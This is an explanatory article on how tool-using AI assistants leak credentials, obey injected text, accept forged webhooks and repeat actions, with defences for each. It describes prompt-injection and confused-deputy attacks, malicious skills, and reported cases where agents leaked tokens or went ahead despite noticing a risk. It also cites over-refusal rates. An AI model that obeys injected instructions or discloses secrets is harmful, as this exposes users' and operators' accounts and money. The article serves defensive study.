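# Leaked credentials, unintended API calls, forged webhooks and missing rate limits in AI assistants that use tools

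## What happens when an AI assistant calls an outside service?

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs ordinary software that carries out its requests and returns the results. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses a request, reads the result and continues until the task ends. An assistant is the product that a company builds on an agent. Each request is a tool call, a short structured text with a tool's name and some arguments. Most tool calls result in a request to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. APIs usually require a credential, or secret, to prove that the caller is authorized. Credentials include API keys, passwords, access tokens and signing keys.

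Calling an outside service is risky because the assistant needs credentials to act, and the model chooses which calls to make based on text that may be wrong or malicious. The credentials can leak through the model. The assistant can also make calls that nobody asked for, accept a forged message as a real event, or repeat a costly action without limit.

An online shop might have a support assistant that answers customers in a chat window. The assistant has tools to look up orders, issue refunds through the shop's payment processor, and send email. The payment processor also sends messages to the shop, for example when a payment goes through. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, includes a scenario with a similar setup, in which an attacker gets into a support-ticket agent through a third-party component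 and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop should leave refunds to its staff, and it needs controls if it lets the assistant issue them.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks where order 4417 is. The shop's application first assembles a request to the model containing the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the customer's message. Each tool description has a name, a plain-language explanation, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The model's context is all the text it reads at a given step.

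The model then writes a tool call, which might look like this:

`{"name": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}`

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who use the company's Claude models, explains that the application's own code, rather than the model, then reads the name and arguments and runs the matching operation. The model receives the schema before the call and the result after it, but never receives the code.

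That code, often called a handler, fetches the credential for the order system, adds it to an HTTP request, and sends the request. The order system checks the credential and returns the order's status. The handler adds this answer to the conversation as a tool result, and the application sends the model the whole conversation, including the original messages, the model's tool call, and the result. The model then either writes another call or answers the customer. Because the application resends the conversation at each turn, text that enters the context early normally stays there for later steps.

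Errors reach the model by the same route. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises developers to return instructive error messages so that the model can correct itself and try again. This makes assistants more robust, but whatever a failing service puts in its error text also enters the model's context, and the model may immediately retry a failed action.

Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. A single request from the application can trigger several searches before a response comes back, and checks in the shop's own handlers do not cover them.

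### Where a secret can be, and who can read it there

In the order lookup, the credential appeared only in the handler and the outgoing request, never in the context. Developers do not always build it that way. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a post from a company that sells identity software, describes a pattern in tools that send push notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer makes it one of the tool's arguments. The model then has to supply the key, so the developer also pastes its value into the system prompt. The tool works, but the key stays in the context for the whole session, where a customer's question or a hostile document can get the model to reveal it. To fix this, the developer only has to delete the argument and have the handler fetch the key after the model has chosen the call.

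| Point in the cycle | How a secret gets there | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions | A developer writes it in | The model, the company that hosts the model, and anyone who gets the model to repeat it |
| User's message | The user pastes it into the chat | The same, plus staff who can open the chat history |
| Tool call | The model copies it from the context into an argument | The handler, the tool's operator, and anyone with access to the call logs |
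| Handler | The code fetches it from protected storage | The application's code and the people who administer it |
| Request to the service | The handler adds it | The receiving service and any intermediary that decrypts the traffic |
| Tool result or error | The service or a file returns it | The model, and so everyone who can read the context |

Each place in the table can also produce lasting copies of a key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, model-generated code and error reports as places where a key can end up after someone pastes it into a prompt. A key can also end up in debug output. Engineers designed these systems to retain and retrieve text, so a later search for every copy of the key may well miss one. Kenney and colleagues work for a company that sells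 a product to address this problem, but their list follows from how agents store their work.

### Keys, tokens and permissions

An API key is a string of characters that a service issues to a customer and then accepts as proof of who is calling. Many keys work until somebody revokes them. A key is usually a bearer token, meaning a credential that works for whoever presents it. If a thief copies the shop's key for the payment processor, the processor has no direct way to tell the thief from the shop.

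A token can be limited by scope and audience. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, so a token that only covers reading orders cannot be used to issue refunds. Its audience is the service it was issued for, and other services should refuse it.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose the shop's owner wants the assistant to send email from the shop's mailbox. The application directs the owner to the mail provider's authorization server, where the owner signs in and approves the sending of mail. The server then issues an access token whose scope is limited to sending mail, and the application attaches the token to each request. The owner can later withdraw the access without changing the password.

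Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an assistant with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard, replaces these separate connections with a common format. A service, or somebody acting for it, runs an MCP server that offers tools. The assistant's side runs a client, which requests the list of tools, passes their descriptions to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. Access to a protected server works through OAuth. Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an authorization server deals with the user and issues the tokens. Under an earlier revision of the rules, clients had to send the token in a header with every request and never in a web address, and servers had to reject tokens that were not meant for them.

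The protocol leaves much of the safety work to the people who implement it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, so developers can build an assistant that never asks. The specification also describes a case in which a secret passes through the model by design. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back with the next call. The identifier is just a name if the server authenticates its callers. Otherwise it is a bearer token sitting in the model's context, so the specification recommends making it hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

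A skill is an installable package of written instructions and scripts that extends an agent. When the agent invokes a skill, its instructions are added to the model's context. Auth0 gives the example of a skill for posting to the chat service Slack whose instructions include the access token. Telling the model never to reveal the token offers little protection, because models do not always follow instructions.

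All the requests so far start with the shop, but the shop also receives webhooks, which are HTTP requests that one service sends to another's address to report an event. When a customer pays, the payment processor sends a webhook to an address at the shop, and the shop's software marks the order as paid or passes the news to the assistant. The shop's own keys don't help it check this message, because the sender has to prove its identity to the shop. Payment processors commonly do this with an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret that both sides hold. A matching code shows that the message is unaltered and came from a holder of the secret.

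### Why a model obeys text that it should only read

Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that causes the model to follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. For example, a customer of the shop could write in an order's delivery notes that support agents must refund the order in full. When someone asks about that order weeks later, the lookup tool returns the notes along with the shipping status, and the instruction enters the model's context. Security writers call this indirect injection because the text arrives through a document or tool rather than the chat window. Tool descriptions can also carry injected instructions, since the model reads them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, whether or not the descriptions are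 honest.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form field and a poorly written program passes it on as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine cannot execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix. A model processes all its text in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can filter the input, mark the untrusted parts, or train the model to give priority to its operator, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never go away,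 as SQL injection largely has.

Modern models receive text with labels that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools, and they are trained to obey the first two and merely use the third. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They wrapped the same neutral web passages in each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifier to real conversations and changed the labels. Text phrased like a user's request still registered mostly as user text when it was labelled as tool output. Stating that the following words came from the user also made them register more strongly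 as user text. The more strongly an injected command registered this way, the more often the agent carried it out.

The internal measurements cover four models of moderate size, so the mechanism may differ in the largest ones. If it holds there, it explains why models often resist well-known injections but follow ones with new wording. This would be because they have learned to recognise particular attacks and do not reliably track where a text came from. More training on attacks helps up to a point, but a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will also balk when its own user asks for one. The shop therefore cannot let refund payments depend on the model noticing that delivery notes should not contain instructions.

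### The confused deputy

An assistant that refunds an order because of a delivery note is a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The idea is decades older than language models. In the original case, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. Without stealing a password or breaking into the system, a user who lacked that permission got the compiler to overwrite the billing file by naming it as the output file.

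The attack leaves misleading records. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. The shop would have the same problem, because its payment processor would list the bad refund as an ordinary refund from the support assistant.

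A programmer can fix the compiler by making it open the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no equivalent fix exists inside the model. He advises assuming that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can use every tool it can call, and limiting what those tools can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

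### Four failures in one shop

The shop's assistant can fail in each of the four ways, even with the same few tools:

- **A secret leaks.** A developer puts the payment processor's key into the system prompt, and the assistant repeats it to a customer who asks for its instructions.
- **A call exceeds the request.** A customer asks only where a parcel is, and the assistant refunds the order because of a sentence in the delivery notes.
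- **A forged webhook passes as real.** A stranger sends the shop's webhook address a notice that a customer has paid twice, and the assistant refunds a payment that never took place.
- **An action repeats without limit.** The payment processor answers slowly, the assistant takes the silence for a failure, and it issues the same refund again and again.

A refund is a sensitive action, meaning one that is costly, hard to reverse or visible to outsiders. So are deletions, mass emails and permission changes. Most of the defences are in software outside the model. A credential broker holds the secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. A policy check allows or refuses a call according to a fixed rule, such as one that refuses any refund larger than the original payment. A rate limit caps how many requests or actions an identity may make in a given time. An idempotency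 key, which the slow refund needed, is a unique label on a request that lets the receiver carry it out only once even if it arrives several times.

### What is old and what the model adds

Most of these defences predate language models. Companies have long kept keys in protected storage and replaced them on a schedule, and payment processors were signing webhooks before AI assistants began reading them. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, dates back at least to the 1970s, as does the rule that a system should check every access, not just the first. Kenney and colleagues therefore treat the agent as a new component to which these principles apply.

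The component does behave differently from the software those principles were developed for. On an ordinary refund page, a programmer decided in advance which click leads to which request, and a reviewer can read the conditions in the code. In the assistant, the model chooses each call during use, and the same customer message may lead to different calls on different days. The refund page only stores a delivery note as a string of characters, but the assistant reads the note and may act on it. The refund page also has no reason to keep a transcript of everything it handled, while the assistant needs one to continue its work, and its operators often save the transcript afterwards.

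These differences also limit what any single defence can do. Keeping the payment key out of the context removes most of the places from which it could leak, but does not protect against the delivery note. Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent without any secret can still call for a destructive operation that its connection permits. The shop's handler would add the key to the unwanted refund request just as it would to a proper one.

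## How do secrets reach the model and leak from it?

A key that stays in the handler cannot leak through the model, because the model never reads it. It can leak once a person or a program copies it somewhere the model does read. Kenney and colleagues divide what can happen next into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

The shop's payment key could go through every stage. An employee introduces it by pasting it into the assistant's chat to fix a stuck refund. It propagates when the application saves the conversation, a logging tool copies it, and the assistant writes the key into a script. Weeks later, a trigger makes the assistant disclose or misuse the key. The trigger can be a hostile instruction, but Kenney and colleagues also count ordinary mistakes by the model, so this stage does not need an attacker. In the execution stage, whoever has the key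 issues refunds or reads payment records, within the payment processor's limits. The key persists because it is a long-lived bearer token that still works after the shop closes the chat.

Developers can prevent introduction and propagation by keeping the key out of the context and the environment where the agent's code runs, so that it can't be copied from either. Execution and persistence depend on how much the key permits and how long it stays valid, which hiding it from the model doesn't change. After a leak, deleting the chat message leaves the other copies in place, so the shop has to replace the key.

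### Ways into the context

Users paste keys into chat because it is the quickest way to get a task done, and sometimes the assistant asks them to. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe testing OpenClaw for the identity company Okta. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. When they asked it to set up a scheduled task on the social network X, it requested the account's credentials in the chat. The chat ran through a Telegram bot without end-to-end encryption, so Telegram and anyone else with access to the chat could have read the credentials.

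Kenney and colleagues advise operators to detect and block strings that look like keys in chat input, and to offer a one-click connection to the service instead. The connection matters because blocked users often look for a workaround. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two cases found by the security company NordLayer. In one, an assistant appeared unable to open some pages through its official connection to a company's internal documentation, so an employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did.

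Some keys reach the model because developers put them in system prompts and tool descriptions. Auth0 points out that this mistake produces no error or log entry. Coding assistants also load a project's instruction file into the context, including any key in it. *The New .env*, a study by the security vendor Radware, covers 29,609 of the instruction files that developers write for Google's Gemini. Radware counted 62 confirmed keys in them, or 142 (about one for every 200 files) with weaker matches included. Some developers rely on ignore files, which list the files that an assistant should not open. According to Auth0, these only stop the assistant from reading a listed file on its own initiative, and don't remove a key that the application's code has already put into the prompt.

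Many programs keep their settings in an environment file, usually named `.env`, a plain list of names and values that often includes passwords. If an agent opens the whole file to get one value, every other secret in it enters the context too. When a service does not support OAuth, OpenClaw can also store secrets in its own unencrypted configuration file, and Kirk and Daly note that the agent can read that file.

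Error messages can include the request that failed. Some services, such as the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, take the key in the web address, so an error that includes the address also exposes the key. Detailed errors help the model correct itself, so the handler should pass on the reason for the failure but leave out the request.

When an agent types a key into a command, the key becomes part of the tool call and stays in the conversation. Other programs on the same computer may also be able to read it, since operating systems list running programs along with their arguments. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can leave a longer-lasting copy on disk. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a new command. If the developer chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command, including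 any key, to a hidden file in the project's folder. From there the key can end up in a public repository.

Operators also send records of an agent's runs to monitoring services to find faults. These records can contain prompts, tool calls and results, so a key in any of them reaches another company's servers. Kenney and colleagues estimate that keeping keys away from the agent only halves the priority score of leaks through logs and errors, though the scores are expert judgements rather than measurements.

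### A survey of 17,022 skills

The most detailed count of such leaks is from a study of skills. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that the marketplace SkillsMP contained on 12 February 2026. Many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so a skill can read configuration files and environment variables. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep keys in them.

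Chen and colleagues first filtered the skills statically, without running them. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of common keys, and dropped the 8,343 skills that had none. In the instructions, they kept passages that mentioned a credential close to a verb such as "send" or "log", along with phrases typical of prompt injection or deception. In the code, they looked for credentials passed directly to a function that prints text, writes a file or sends data over the network. This left 3,156 skills.

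They then ran each of these skills in an isolated sandbox with Claude Code and a set of mock credentials. Each mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace any leak. Every skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed, such as an instruction in a web page to output the API key. The 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two benign runs or any hostile run went on to manual review.

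Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills because the sandbox could not distinguish a leak from proper use, such as a skill sending a key to the service it was built for. They compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and judged 907 harmless. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues. Chen and colleagues attributed the issues in 437 of these skills to negligence and classed the other 83 skills as malicious.

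| Pattern in negligent skills | Where the secret appears | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, API responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, process parameters, web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 | 5 |

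The paper's best-known figure, that debug logging causes 73.5% of vulnerabilities, comes from the first row of this table (1,007 of the 1,371 issues in negligent skills). Those 1,007 issues are 59% of all 1,708. The figure counts issues rather than skills, so a skill with many print statements affects it more than a skill with few.

Print statements are so prominent because agent frameworks return a script's printed output to the model, which needs it to determine whether the script worked. A developer at a terminal prints a token, checks it and forgets about it, but when an agent runs the same script, the token stays in the model's context for the rest of the session. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Anyone who could talk to the assistant afterwards could ask it for both.

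The rarest pattern, with five cases, is easy to overlook. A skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a private signing key to the computer's temporary folder, which other programs can read on most Unix systems. A scan of the skill's source code would not find the key, because the skill creates the file only when it runs.

About 72% of the cases of hardcoded credentials had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, the notes developers attach to changes. Chen and colleagues infer that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. But they give no comparable figure for the harmless skills, so the 72% may mostly reflect how many people write skills with AI.

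One of the 83 malicious skills advertised weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. Such a skill does not need to trick the model into revealing anything, and the secret may never appear in the model's context. More than a third of the malicious skills combined several techniques, typically disguised code and a way to control the computer remotely.

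Chen and colleagues also report that they had to read the instructions and the code together for 76.3% of the affected skills. The code search alone had flagged about nine in ten of the skills that entered the sandbox, so the instructions probably mattered most for deciding whether a use of a credential was legitimate. A scanner that reads only code would have difficulty making that decision.

Some of the paper's figures do not quite agree. It reports that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but also that 107 repositories removed such credentials, which equals the total number of affected skills. The percentage may count individual issues instead of skills. The 3.1% figure is also probably too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret after a program copied it into another variable. All the skills came from one marketplace.

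### Leaks in routine work

Chen and colleagues' sandbox tests distinguish leaks that happen in normal use from leaks that need an attacker. Of the 437 negligent skills, 200, or nearly half, leaked in at least two of the three benign runs. The other 237 leaked under attack, but at most once in normal use. Elsewhere the paper reports that 466 of 520 skills leak during normal execution, but only 283, including the malicious ones, met its own threshold for benign runs. The larger number probably includes skills that leaked only under attack.

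In NordLayer's other case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions were to take an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code, from an environment file that also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. According to TechRadar, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service in each of 10 sessions over three weeks.

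In one session, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed further passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The only account comes from NordLayer, which sells monitoring for such assistants. Still, every step in it follows from how the company had set up the task. The assistant needed a single token, its instructions pointed to a file full of secrets, and the tool returned the whole file. A warning would not carry over to the next session, because the assistant started each one without the earlier conversation. A lasting fix would be a small script that takes the token from protected storage, makes the GitLab request itself, and prints only the proposed changes. The assistant would then have no reason to search for the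 token when a file is missing.

Kirk and Daly saw a similar order of events when they asked an OpenClaw agent for the refresh token of a test Gmail account. The agent posted the token in the chat, then warned that this was a security risk and advised them to revoke it. By then the token was already on Telegram's servers, so the warning helped only with the clean-up.

### Leaks that an attacker triggers

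An attacker may need only a web page to steal an agent's credentials. Kirk and Daly built a site for a fictitious pie business, with an inquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details, and told an agent to fill it in. The agent wrote its entire credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub personal access token.

The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small "uncensored" model meant to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models. The form contained no hidden instructions or requests for secrets, so this was not a test of prompt injection. The result does show what can happen when an agent with access to a credential store visits a page that somebody else controls.

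Kirk and Daly's tests with Anthropic's models are more relevant to ordinary products. In one, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account from which a user controlled an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could read the computer's password store. The attacker asked it to retrieve an OAuth token without showing it in Telegram, since that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and offered to display the refresh token in a terminal window on the computer's screen. The attacker then restarted the agent, which cleared its context, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent a screenshot showing the token to the chat.

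The restart erased the agent's caution, which existed only in the conversation, but left its permission to read the password store, which was a setting on the computer. In another test, an agent on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker, because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some entries in the password store. Kirk and Daly also found that Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and grew more cautious after repeated attempts. These are single demonstrations, with no rates reported, by a company that sells access controls for agents.

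### How often do models disclose what they hold?

The three benchmarks below report leak rates, but none isolates how often a model reveals an API key that a tool has printed. The closest is *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which tests phishing, in which a fake page poses as a real service to collect passwords. *CredLeakBench* gave seven models tools for opening pages and submitting forms, along with synthetic account details for fictional users. It paired each phishing scenario with a legitimate one and counted a leak only if the model submitted account data to an unauthorized page.

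In the directed setting, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in, while in the autonomous setting the user only asks the agent to sort through an inbox. False refusals are legitimate cases in which the agent submitted no form.

| Model | Leaks when told to log in | False refusals when told to log in | Leaks when sorting the inbox | False refusals when sorting the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
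| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of the directed cases. Every model leaked less when sorting the inbox, but also left far more legitimate requests unanswered. Ahmed and colleagues treat these unanswered requests as a loss of usefulness, which is debatable because nobody had asked the agent to log in anywhere and some users would prefer it to wait.

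The leak rates also depend on what counts as an unauthorized page. Ahmed and colleagues include unencrypted pages at the correct address. When told to log in, Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of these cases, but in only 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. Unencrypted pages made up an eighth of the phishing cases but more than a third of the leaks when the model was told to log in. Sending a password over an unencrypted connection is a mistake because others on the network may be able to read it, but it is a different mistake from giving the password to an impostor.

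Much of the weakness comes from the agents not checking the address at all. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official address and told it to compare addresses, its leak rate in the directed setting fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more legitimate logins. Ordinary software could make this comparison every time, without relying on the model. General caution in the user's wording worked less well. It reduced leaks for every model in the directed setting, but most models also completed fewer legitimate logins.

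*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) traces data through multi-agent systems. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and each includes private information, only a small part of which is needed for the task. The paper identifies seven channels through which the rest could leak, including tool arguments, logs and saved files, and measures three of them at scale. Private data appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents.

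By these figures, the data leaked only internally in about 42% of the runs, and a check of the final answer would miss those leaks. The standard is strict, because a needless detail in a message between two of a company's own agents counts as a leak even if no outsider reads it. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now, and the data were medical records and salaries rather than keys. But an internal copy of a key still belongs to the propagation stage. If the shop split its assistant into a support agent and a refund agent, it would have to monitor the messages between them as well as the replies to customers.

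A leak may not appear in the transcript. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that installs a malicious package. The package's installer sends the computer's credentials to an attacker, but the transcript shows only an install command and a success message. The researchers therefore checked for harm in the receiving server's records and the state of the files.

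The benchmark has 212 risky coding tasks, and sensitive data leakage is one of its nine types of harm. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused verified harm on 20.9% of the tasks whose harmless version it could reliably do. That figure covers all nine types and counts a task if harm occurred in any of four runs, with permission prompts turned off. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 noted that a change its user wanted would expose customer data to anyone with a link. It considered pausing but went ahead, citing its instructions to work without approval. In another run, the same model stopped at that point. As with the Gmail token, recognising the danger did not reliably prevent the disclosure.

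### Removing secrets from output and logs

Redaction means replacing a secret with a placeholder before passing the text on. Chen and colleagues recommend redacting a script's output before it enters the context, which would directly address the print statements in their survey. Redaction is most useful there because a secret removed at that point never enters the conversation or the copies made from it. Kenney and colleagues also recommend filtering what users type and what the system writes to its logs.

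Removing secrets from logs is simpler, because much of the content is labelled. Software can remove every authorization header, cookie, signed web address (one that grants access by itself) and key in a web address without recognising the secret. Kenney and colleagues suggest keeping the name of the connection, the decision of the policy check and an identifier that links related entries, so that investigators can still reconstruct what happened. The shop's handler can also search for the exact text of the keys it holds, whatever their format, but this would miss secrets it doesn't know about, such as a password that a customer pastes into the chat.

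Redaction tools mostly use pattern matching to find secrets. Each rule is a regular expression, which describes a string's format. For keys from the email service SendGrid, a rule might look for the letters "SG", a dot, and then runs of 22 and 43 permitted characters. Some secrets have no distinctive beginning, so their rules also require a nearby word such as `aws_secret`. Many tools add an entropy check, which flags long strings whose characters look random.

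Even keys in known formats can go undetected. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three tools that search source code for secrets, one of them Mishra's own. Mishra generated keys from a tool's rules and placed them in twelve contexts, such as inside quotation marks or in a web address. The rules in Mishra's tool caught at least 99.7% of the keys in ten contexts, but only 52% when a key ended in a hyphen.

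The affected rules required the key to end at a word boundary, and regular expressions do not count a hyphen as part of a word. A SendGrid key can end in any of 64 characters, so one key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and the tool missed all of those. Its entropy check also missed them because it skipped strings that contain a dot. Another tool, Gitleaks, missed keys of most types when an unexpected character followed them. TruffleHog did not have this problem but covered the fewest types of key.

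Redaction uses the same kind of rule, so it can fail in the same way, though with slightly different consequences. Some of the faulty rules allowed keys of varying length and often matched everything except the final hyphen. A redactor with such a rule would leave a stray hyphen, which is useless to a thief. The SendGrid rule has a fixed length and would let the whole key through. Mishra's first attempted repair fixed the hyphen problem but made two rules fail on cases they had previously handled, which showed up only when the full set of tests ran again. Operators who write their own rules should test them with the kinds of output their tools produce.

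Secret detectors also raise false alarms. Mishra's tool reported ten secrets in 292,527 lines of real code, and all ten were false alarms. Someone reviewing code can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but in a running agent, redaction might remove an order number or a shopping basket's identifier, which would make the model's next call fail.

Language models can help sort real secrets from lookalikes. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.985 on 3,000 candidates, half of them real secrets. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of secrets found, and 1 is perfect. The candidates all came from a pattern search, so the result doesn't measure how well the model finds secrets that the patterns missed. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) describes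 a tool that uses language models without fixed patterns. In Android apps, the tool found types of keys that rule-based scanners had missed, including keys for OpenAI's API. Any model that checks text for secrets has to read them, so the shop would need to run it on a system it already trusts with its keys.

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that an exact search for planted markers caught only 8% of the leaks in their benchmark. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model raised it to 93%. Most of the leaks they looked for were paraphrases, such as a diagnosis stated in different words. Pattern matching should do better with keys, since a paraphrased key doesn't work.

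A filter can miss a key that has changed in appearance but still works. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample contained a client secret in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse but that hides the secret's usual format. An agent might also return half of a key in one tool result and half in the next, and a filter that checks each result separately would miss both. In Kirk and Daly's screenshot test, the token left the computer as an image, which a text filter cannot read. Keys from a new service may not match any rule until somebody writes one for them. Ordinary passwords are even harder to detect, because a pet's name followed by a year has no fixed prefix or length and does not look random. A rule loose enough to catch it would also remove much of the shop's normal correspondence.

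## How many keys leak through files and repositories, and what happens to them afterwards?

Many leaks leave a key in a file, and files from software projects often become public. Developers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder in which the program git records each set of changes as a commit. GitHub is the largest host of repositories, and anyone can read the public ones. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, scans them continuously. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

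The number of public commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, faster than the number of leaked secrets, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Leaks therefore rose because people committed more code, not because they were more careless with each commit.

GitGuardian's software looks for known key formats and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets that don't follow a known format. To keep the years comparable, the company reran its improved false-alarm filter on data going back to 2021. It puts the filter's precision at about 99%, based on internal tests.

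About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Some of that increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services. Keys from new providers leak more easily because GitHub's block on uploads containing common types of key doesn't cover them at first. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025.

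GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, which list the servers an assistant can use and how to start them. Setup instructions for popular servers often include putting the key directly in these files. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of the secrets, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The true share is probably higher, because the company cannot test many kinds of secret.

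GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories probably belonged to its customers, who may not be typical.

### Do coding agents leak more keys than people?

GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code, which it identified by a line that Claude Code adds to the commit message. The rate for all public commits was 1.5%. That figure equals the total number of secrets divided by the number of commits, so a commit with ten secrets seems to count ten times.

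The monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%), about 2.4 times the rate for people working without it. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the human rate. GitGuardian must have calculated its 3.2% average for the year differently, because a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the commits. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits, so each had more places where a secret could appear. When leaks are counted per line instead of per commit, the August gap shrinks from 2.4 times to about 1.2 times. By the end of the year, the difference in size had disappeared, and so had most of the difference in leaks.

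The people and projects also differed. Claude Code attracted many newcomers to programming, who may not know that a key doesn't belong in code. People also use it for quick prototypes, where they are more likely to paste in a key to get something working. Other projects built with it connect to many outside services and so need more keys. Any of these could raise the leak rate even if the agent handled keys as a person would. Researchers would have to compare similar developers doing the same tasks with and without the agent to isolate its effect.

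GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to publish. It links the later fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, or to changes in how people worked with it. But the rate had already peaked in the summer. Monthly commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most December users had not been using the tool in the spring, which could also explain some of the fall.

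### How an approved command becomes a published password

Claude Code saves permanently approved commands in a hidden file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. If a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a database query that starts with `PGPASSWORD=harbour7 psql`, the file will contain a rule that includes the password.

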